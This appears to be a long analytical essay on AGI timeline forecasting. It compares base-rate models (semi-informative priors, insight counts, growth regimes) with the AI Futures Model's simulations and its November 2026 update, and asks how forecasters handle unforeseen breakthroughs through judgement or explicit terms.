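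| Chance of a discovery within | Known rate of 0.05 a year | Unknown rate, mean 0.05 | Known rate, same median as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22% | 20% | 16% |
| 20 years | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 years | 92% | 71% | 82% |
| 100 years | 99.3% | 83% | 97% |
| 200 years | 99.995% | 91% | 99.9% |

Replacing a known discovery rate with an uncertain one that has the same mean hardly changes the chance of a discovery within five years, but it raises the median wait from 14 years to 20 and makes the average wait infinite. If the median wait is kept the same instead, the chance of a discovery within five years rises from 16% to 20%, and the chance of waiting more than 200 years rises from 0.1% to 9%.

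After 50 years without a discovery, the forecaster who started out unsure of the rate has lowered the estimate from one discovery every 20 years to one every 70.

### Several steps in sequence

Davidson's basic model makes AGI most likely in the first year of research, which is absurd if AGI needs several advances that build on each other. He therefore simulated a version with separate steps, each with its own unknown difficulty, in which researchers can complete at most one step per trial. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stays below the one-step model's for about 50 years and then exceeds it.

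Surprisingly, extra steps don't make AGI by 2036 less likely. In a related version where AGI needs several independent advances in any order, requiring two advances instead of one raises the probability by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%. Davidson fixed the chance of success within the first century, so requiring more advances moves probability from the early decades to later ones, including 2020–36. The model also leaves open how many of the advances researchers have already made, so only one may be missing.

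The result reverses if the forecaster knows that several advances are missing. Under Laplace's original rule, one missing advance gives the 20% chance by 2036. If three independent advances are missing, the chance is 20% cubed, or 0.8%. Saying that AGI needs many breakthroughs is therefore not enough reason to expect it late, because the delay depends on how many of them remain.

### Counting insights

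The Median Group tried to estimate how many insights remain to be found before AGI. It compiled a list of past AI insights, meaning fundamental advances that let AI do more with the same resources. As Epoch AI describes the model, it uses discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fits a straight line to their number since 1945. In the model, future insights arrive at the same rate, and AGI arrives when researchers have found all the remaining ones.

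Here the rate of discovery is known and the number of discoveries is not. Users can enter their own guess at the fraction already found or use a Pareto distribution, a fat-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value. If researchers have found $n$ insights, the chance that AGI needs more than $x$ is $(n/x)^\alpha$. Insights accumulate in proportion to time, so if the count began near zero in 1945 and $t_0$ years have passed since then, the chance that AGI takes more than $T$ further years is

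$$\left(\frac{t_0}{t_0+T}\right)^\alpha$$

This is the gamma–Poisson formula again, with the time already spent in place of $b$. Waiting for an unknown number of discoveries that arrive at a known rate gives the same late tail as waiting for one discovery that arrives at an unknown rate.

Epoch AI reports a 10% chance by 2060 and a median after the year 3000 for this model. An exponent of 1/4, with years counted from 2020, roughly reproduces these figures. This prior is very pessimistic because it implies a 56% chance that researchers have found less than a tenth of the insights they need. The median date depends mostly on this assumption and little on the historical list.

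Epoch AI points out that the straight line could be wrong in either direction, because researchers may already have found the easy insights or may find new ones faster as investment grows. The count also weights every insight equally, so the Transformer adds no more to it than a discovery that barely qualifies.

### Waiting for a new growth regime

*Phase transitions and AGI*, a post on LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to economic history. It builds on the economist Robin Hanson's division of the past into phases of foraging, farming and industry, each growing much faster than the last. World output doubled about 8.9 times during the foraging phase and 7.5 times during farming. The industrial phase has already lasted at least ten doublings, and the question is how many more there will be before the next phase begins.

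If the number of doublings in a phase follows an exponential distribution with an unknown rate, the two completed phases give a gamma distribution with $a = 2$ and $b = 8.9 + 7.5 = 16.4$. The ten doublings since then raise $b$ to 26.4. The chance that the industrial phase lasts more than $x$ further doublings is therefore

$$\left(\frac{26.4}{26.4+x}\right)^2$$

The median is about 11 more doublings, or 220 years at the present pace of one every 20 years.

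The post also models the number of doublings with a Pareto distribution, again with an unknown exponent. This makes the tail much fatter, because a Pareto distribution has a power-law tail even when the exponent is known. With the same data, the median rises to about 175 further doublings, or 3,500 years, and the 90th percentile is over 28 million doublings. The chance of a transition within the next four doublings falls from 25% to 8.5%. The post favors the exponential version, partly because even 9,000 doublings of the world economy may be physically impossible. It gives a 65% chance that AI would cause the next transition if one came within about a century.

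Two completed phases are very little evidence, and they may not be separate phases. In the comments, critics argued that growth had accelerated continuously, and one cited estimates that Britain's economy was already growing 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, before it reached 2%. The post's author conceded that the evidence for sudden transitions was less clear than he had thought.

### The forecasts of 2022 and what happened next

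Epoch AI compared these models with Cotra's "Biological Anchors" and with public forecasts from October 2022. The weights in the table are averages of how much its staff trusted each model.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Growth regimes | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
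| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |

The models define their milestones differently, and Epoch AI interpolated some of the values, so small differences mean little. All four put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 3% to 8%, but Cotra's probability for 2050 is more than four times that of any other model. Hers is the only one of the four that measures AI's progress towards a threshold.

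The absence of AGI at the end of 2026 barely helps us choose between these forecasts, since each made it unlikely by now. Progress in the meantime is more informative. Effective compute has grown faster than even Cotra expected, and Kwa's median date for almost fully automated AI research is 2032, two decades before the median for AGI in Cotra's model.

Davidson's method can't account for any of this. The calendar-year version counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, which lowers the chance for the following year from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson calculated that his overall estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. He warned that the method leaves out how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. That omission was a reason to lower the near-term probabilities in 2021, but by 2026 it has become a reason to raise them.

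His low-end forecasts of inputs were also too cautious. In one scenario, the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million, which would buy about 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at his projected prices. If the largest runs used about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 and have grown 4.1-fold a year since, they reached that number of operations in about 2026.

The insight model fits recent history poorly for a different reason. If insights had arrived at a constant rate since 1945, the six years after 2020 would have added only 8% to the stock, yet AI improved enormously in that time. Developers got much of this improvement from scaling up methods they already had. This shows that a count of insights is a bad measure of how fast AI is approaching AGI, though it doesn't prove that existing methods will get there.

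Forecasters have responded by relying less on such models. Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, shortened its timelines considerably in an update to its 2022 forecast. Epoch AI attributes much of the change to a shift from general base rates to models of AI progress itself. Predictions from models of AI progress can also be too early. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on estimates of the brain's computing power, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

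### Required and optional breakthroughs

Epoch AI suggests that the heavy late tails mostly represent futures in which AGI requires several unforeseen breakthroughs. By contrast, the jumps in earlier sections can only bring the milestone forward, because progress continues without them.

Suppose the time existing trends would take to reach a milestone is normally distributed, with a mean of 15 years and a standard deviation of five. A breakthrough arrives independently, once in 20 years on average. If the breakthrough is optional, the milestone arrives with the trend or the breakthrough, whichever comes first, and if it is required, the milestone arrives only once both have. The unknown rates are those in the earlier table.

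| Assumption | Within 5 years | Median (years) | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 2.3% | 15 | 0.1% |
| Optional breakthrough, known rate | 24% | 10 | 0.03% |
| Optional breakthrough, unknown rate | 22% | 11 | 0.05% |
| Required breakthrough, known rate | 0.5% | 19 | 22% |
| Required breakthrough, unknown rate | 0.5% | 23 | 40% |
| Even chance of optional or required, known rate | 12% | 15 | 11% |

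The same breakthrough, at the same rate, makes reaching the milestone within five years ten times as likely if the breakthrough is optional, but about a fifth as likely if it is required. Not knowing the rate adds a fat tail of late arrival dates only if the breakthrough is required, because otherwise the trend reaches the milestone without it.

The last row describes a forecaster who can't tell whether existing methods are enough. The median is almost the same as with no breakthrough, but arrival within five years is about five times as likely, and the chance of waiting more than 30 years rises from 0.1% to 11%.

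## The AI Futures Model, which weights scenarios and adjusts by judgement

The AI Futures Model, the 33-parameter simulation that Kwa simplified, includes neither an optional nor a required breakthrough. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The group's forecasters run the simulation with their own parameters, then adjust the results by hand, partly to account for what the simulation leaves out. Understanding how they treat breakthroughs therefore requires looking at both the equations and the hand adjustments.

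### From coding to superintelligence

The original version, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, or its *time horizon*. The forecaster extends the trend in these measurements and guesses how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a leading company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. This guess determines how much effective compute the company needs, and the simulation calculates when the company will have it, given the growth of compute and human labour and the help AI already gives researchers.

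The model tracks research taste separately from coding, because somebody still has to choose the experiments after coding is automated. When AI matches the best human researcher in both, it becomes a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, and the company no longer needs human researchers. The next milestone in takeoff is *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, followed by superintelligence.

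Takeoff speed depends heavily on whether improvements in taste lead to further improvements fast enough to sustain the process. With Lifland's December parameters, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes less than 70% as long as the one before. The simulations therefore include a mixture of regimes, but as in the other simulations, no discovery moves a run from one regime to the other partway through.

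Kwa drew his parameters independently, whereas the AI Futures Project positively correlated those that govern coding and taste. With this correlation, 35% of the simulations that reach the superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder) in 2027 have the fastest kind of takeoff, instead of 17%. The correlation puts more probability on an early milestone followed by a fast takeoff, which a large early breakthrough might also produce.

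### Three ways to set the threshold

By August 2026 the forecasters no longer wanted to rely on time horizon alone, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the threshold: the revenue of the leading AI company, and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

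A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is $U_0$ today, the doubling time is $D$ and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $U_{AC}$, the wait is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. That requires 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The evidence for these inputs is loose. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the milestone to spring 2030. Shortening the doubling time alone, to 3.5 months, would bring it forward from May 2028 to November 2027.

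The AI Futures Project fitted an exponential curve to the leading company's annual revenue as a function of capability. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecaster then guesses how much the company will earn when it first achieves an Automated Coder.

Each forecaster weighted the three resulting distributions, giving uplift the most weight, and the model mixed them. The forecasters then adjusted the mixture by hand. Their August forecasts for Automated Coder, which assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, were as follows:

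| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early tails nearly agree, while the late tails differ by 40 years.

All three methods gave similar median dates, which Kokotajlo treated as a reason to be somewhat more confident, but it is a fairly weak reason. The methods differ only in how they set the capability an Automated Coder needs. The same simulation then determines how fast capability grows, so an unexpected discovery would move all three dates together. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his.

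### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the August forecasts less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Since a company that needs no human researchers needs no human coders either, their forecast for the researcher also implies that an Automated Coder is likely by the end of 2027, more than two years before Lifland's August median.

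The largest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74.) The probability of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% in the August model, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets.

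They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Rise in research uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
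| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The first method keeps only the simulations that predicted the observed acceleration and takes the new forecast from them. These few runs come from the early tail of the old forecast. The method is sound if the right explanation for the acceleration is among the surviving runs. But those runs accelerated because AI helped with research, since the model includes no other source of unexpected acceleration. If something else caused part of the observed acceleration, the method will overestimate the feedback loop and predict too early a date. When the forecasters also required the acceleration to have been 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates became later.

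In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) proposes such a cause. He largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but now thinks more compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. He also argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. It doesn't address the separate obstacle that people with long timelines usually expect between superhuman research and TED-AI, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields.

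A jump could also account for part of it. Anthropic had concluded in September that Claude Mythos Preview probably shifted its trend upward once, without changing the slope. METR later rejected a jump alone as the explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, informally refits METR's chart and finds that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matches the data quite well. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the change in slope, its contribution would be about 1.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The refit uses a handful of models from one company, so it isn't conclusive, but it shows that the estimated size of the regime change depends on whether the analyst allows for a jump.

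The later stages are just as sensitive to a single assumption. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI's judgement about what is valuable outside the laboratory, which is hard to supervise, improves by 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. Raising the rate to 3, the rate at which research taste improves in the AI Futures Model, brings TED-AI forward to June 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, welcomed the direction of the November update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

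### How the shape of the trend moves the date

Forecasts from the December version depended heavily on whether the time horizon grew exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or *superexponentially*, with each doubling faster than the last. Under superexponential growth, the horizon can become infinite on a finite date. Kokotajlo preferred the superexponential version. Switching to exponential growth while keeping his other parameters delayed his Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Kwa found that changing the same kind of shape parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

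The older *AI 2027* model was also sensitive to the assumed type of growth. With median parameters, it forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth.

A simplified example shows why the shape matters so much. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it, the same time, or 10% more. (The AI Futures Model applies the shape to effective compute instead of calendar time, but the effect is similar.) The table gives the total time in months.

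| Each doubling takes | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 10.8 | 26 | 35 |
| The same time | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| 10% more time | 13.2 | 64 | 229 |

Ten doublings take a horizon of two hours to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The fastest and slowest curves are less than two and a half months apart after three doublings, a gap that measurement noise could easily hide, but more than three years apart after ten. On the fastest curve the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so making the required task a thousand times longer adds only nine months, compared with 40 months on the exponential curve.

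The blogger titotal criticised the *AI 2027* model on these grounds in 2025, arguing that the form of the curve was arbitrary. Lifland and his co-authors gave a mainly theoretical reply. The AI Futures Project argues that AI systems will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, which an exponential curve never does. Readers who disagree can choose an exponential or even slower curve on the model's website.

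This answers the charge that superexponential growth has no justification, but the particular curve may still be arbitrary. Infinity is a reason to expect the trend to bend upward at some point, but it doesn't establish whether the bend has begun, or whether each doubling should take 2% or 20% less time than the last. A trend that stayed exponential for ten years and then jumped would fit the argument equally well. By August the project listed disagreement over the shape among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method. The project also expects uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially, but thinks this matters much less because the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder is closer to today's level and less uncertain.

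Measuring the current growth rate matters about as much as choosing the shape of the growth curve. In December, Kokotajlo found that if time horizons grew exponentially with a doubling time of about four months, the pace since developers began to scale up reinforcement learning, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2030 instead of 2034. He expected the pace to slow, but it didn't over the following months, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Under exponential growth, that change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from 2032 to mid-2030.

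### A yearly chance of a new slope

While listing his doubts about the time-horizon trend, Kokotajlo asked whether forecasters should "model new paradigms as a % chance per year of changing the slope". This would treat a new paradigm as a regime change that begins at a random time. The AI Futures Model didn't adopt the idea.

The simplest version has four inputs. The milestone is $H$ doublings away, the trend currently supplies $g_0$ doublings a year, a new paradigm arrives at rate $\lambda$, and from then on the trend supplies $g_1$ doublings a year. If the paradigm arrives at time $\tau$, before the old trend has reached the milestone, the milestone arrives at

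$$T = \tau + \frac{H - g_0\tau}{g_1}$$

Otherwise it arrives at $H/g_0$. If the new slope is steeper, the chance that the milestone arrives by time $t$ is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - \exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{g_1 t - H}{g_1 - g_0}\right)$$

for any $t$ between $H/g_1$ and $H/g_0$.

Kokotajlo gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. In this example, the milestone is 16 doublings away and the old trend is two doublings a year, so reaching it takes eight years, roughly the wait in his exponential case. New paradigms arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, and only the first affects the trend. In one version, that paradigm doubles the slope. In the other, it is equally likely to double or halve the slope, because a paradigm can also run out.

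| | No change possible | Change doubles the slope | Change doubles or halves the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone within 5 years | 0% | 18% | 9% |
| Milestone within 6 years | 0% | 33% | 16% |
| Median (years) | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Milestone after 12 years | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The term moves the median by six months at most, but it adds substantial probability to tails that previously had almost none. It adds nothing to the probability for the next few years, because it models a breakthrough as a change of slope rather than a jump, and the milestone would still be four years away even if the new paradigm arrived tomorrow.

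A superexponential curve resembles the average of many such histories. Each history is a straight line with one bend, but the bends come at different times, so the average slope rises smoothly. If a forecaster replaced the histories in the middle column with their average, the milestone would always arrive after about 6.4 years. The random version gives only a 37% chance of arrival by then, and a 45% chance that the wait lasts the full eight years. Smooth acceleration can therefore get the pace about right and still leave out both early and late arrivals.

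Estimating $\lambda$ is the hard part, because METR's record of time horizons goes back only to 2019 and has one apparent change of slope, in 2024. One event in about seven years suggests a rate of 0.14 a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one event in nearly 300 years to about four in five years. It is also unclear whether the 2024 change should count. Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing it to the scaling-up of reinforcement learning, a temporary boost, in which case the slope would change again when the boost ended.

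The rate may not be constant either. Kokotajlo considers two limitations of current systems especially plausible: they are poor at learning continuously after deployment, and they need far more data than people do. He doubts that AI companies must solve either one before AI can greatly accelerate research, and expects the relevant paradigm shifts to follow soon after that acceleration. If he is right, $\lambda$ would be low before an Automated Coder and much higher afterwards, as in the Good process. The term would then have little effect on the date of Automated Coder but a considerable effect on the speed of takeoff.

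### What the forecasters changed by hand

Lifland and Halstead both published the model's output next to their own views, so a reader can see how much came from judgement.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Model | Adjusted | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 | Model error, limited data |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 | Part of the same lengthening |
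| Lifland, December 2025 | Takeoff to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% | Automated hardware research and production, research that needs less compute |
| Lifland, December 2025 | The same in under 3 years | 43% | 60% | Mostly hardware and wider economic automation |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | Model too confident, unknown factors |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2035 | nearly 90% | 80% | The same |

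None of these reasons involves a breakthrough. Lifland's adjustment for model error covers bugs and conceptual mistakes in the simulation. He adjusts for data because the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, but synthetic data might be a poor substitute for real data. He predicts a faster takeoff because the simulation ignores factories and chip design. The closest he comes to describing a new way of making progress is suggesting that companies with abundant AI labour might switch to research that depends less on compute.

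Past experience supports the allowance for model error. When the project replaced its *AI 2027* model, the date of the superhuman coder moved back by about five years with median parameters. About two of those years came from smaller benefits from AI assistance, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and partly because of a bug. Updated parameters, slower growth in compute and labour, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about one year. Lifland had already moved his own median later than the old model's, to 2030 instead of December 2028, and in December 2025 he was glad he had. By November 2026 the evidence was pushing him towards earlier dates. Model error can make a forecast too early or too late, and an adjustment that only lengthens the forecast corrects only the first kind.

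In December, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. His reasons include uncertainty about the shape and meaning of the time-horizon trend, his intuition that the milestone wasn't more than five years away, general caution, some private information and the possibility of new paradigms. Nobody can tell exactly how much new paradigms contribute to either probability, but they can account for very little of the 9%, because AI would reach the milestone only some time after a new paradigm changed the trend's slope. The 9% makes more sense as a chance that AI was already closer to the milestone than the measurements suggested.

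Halstead kept the model's probability of about 20% for an Automated Coder arriving between January 2030 and January 2035, but moved ten percentage points from before 2030 to after 2035. This doubled the late tail from about 10% to 20%. He could have reached nearly the same forecast by giving a weight of about one in eight to a scenario in which something blocks the milestone until at least 2035. The obstacle could be a required breakthrough, but Halstead instead mentions the possibility that AI's reasoning and alignment will improve too slowly for companies to rely on it, as well as unknown factors in general. He also had reasons to expect earlier dates, including higher investment in AI than the model assumes and early results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans in research taste on some tasks.

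For takeoff, Halstead wrote his judgement as rules that apply to each simulation:

- To allow for automated hardware research, he drew a maximum takeoff length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. This halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years.
- To allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. If the model had given a 20% chance of a takeoff shorter than that, the rule would cut it to 15%.

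The minimum allows for obstacles the model may have missed, which makes it nearly the opposite of a breakthrough term. The project had in mind a recent example, the time developers need to train new models with better algorithms. Its model ignored this time until August, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The lopsided late tails also have a cause unrelated to breakthroughs. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its forecasts might become less certain if the milestone seemed further away, because compute and labour grow more slowly in later years. The same loss of progress therefore causes a longer delay the later it happens. This helps explain how Lifland's 90th percentile could be 2070 when his median was 2030.

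### Whether judgement can replace a breakthrough term

It is reasonable to leave breakthroughs to judgement. Modelling them as jumps or changes of slope requires estimates of their rate and size, and the available evidence leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of about 200. A forecaster who can't estimate these inputs gains little accuracy by multiplying them together. Forecasters who use judgement can also draw on evidence that no equation includes, such as what researchers at AI companies report about their own work. For someone who only needs a probability of Automated Coder by 2030, a distribution widened by hand may be as good as any other.

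Adjusting by judgement is a worse substitute for modelling the early tail than for modelling the late one. Lifland and Halstead both adjusted their forecasts towards a later Automated Coder, and neither raised the chance of a very early one to allow for a discovery. Their forecasts may include enough probability of current methods proving insufficient, but they include no identifiable probability of somebody finding a much better method next year, apart from any that overlaps with fast parameter draws.

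The larger cost appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose that in August the forecasters had given 5% to a scenario in which an event outside the model, such as a discovery or a surge in experiment compute, made progress look as fast as METR later reported half the time. The ordinary model, with the other 95%, gave such an observation a chance of 4% at most. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the outside event after METR's report would be

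$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.04} \approx 40\%$$

A scenario that hardly affected the August forecast would have made up two fifths of the November one. If the outside event were a one-time jump, that part of the forecast would show a return to the old slope, with the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving considerably later than February 2027. The 5% and the 50% are invented, but in general, when an observation is very unlikely under a model, an alternative with a small initial weight can quickly become important. Filtering the model's own runs leaves that alternative out.

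Lifland and colleagues later asked why the model had been wrong, and considered changes to both its parameters and its structure. They worked quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they reached no strong conclusions. A wider distribution in August would have made the news less surprising, but it would not have helped them explain it.

Halstead's takeoff rules suggest a simple remedy. He had no data on hidden bottlenecks, so he assigned them a probability and an effect within each simulation, where anyone can see the assumption and change it. Kokotajlo's yearly chance of a new slope could be handled the same way. Its rate would still be a guess, but it would be separate from the allowance for bugs, and the forecasters could revise it as they saw whether the trend's slope changed.
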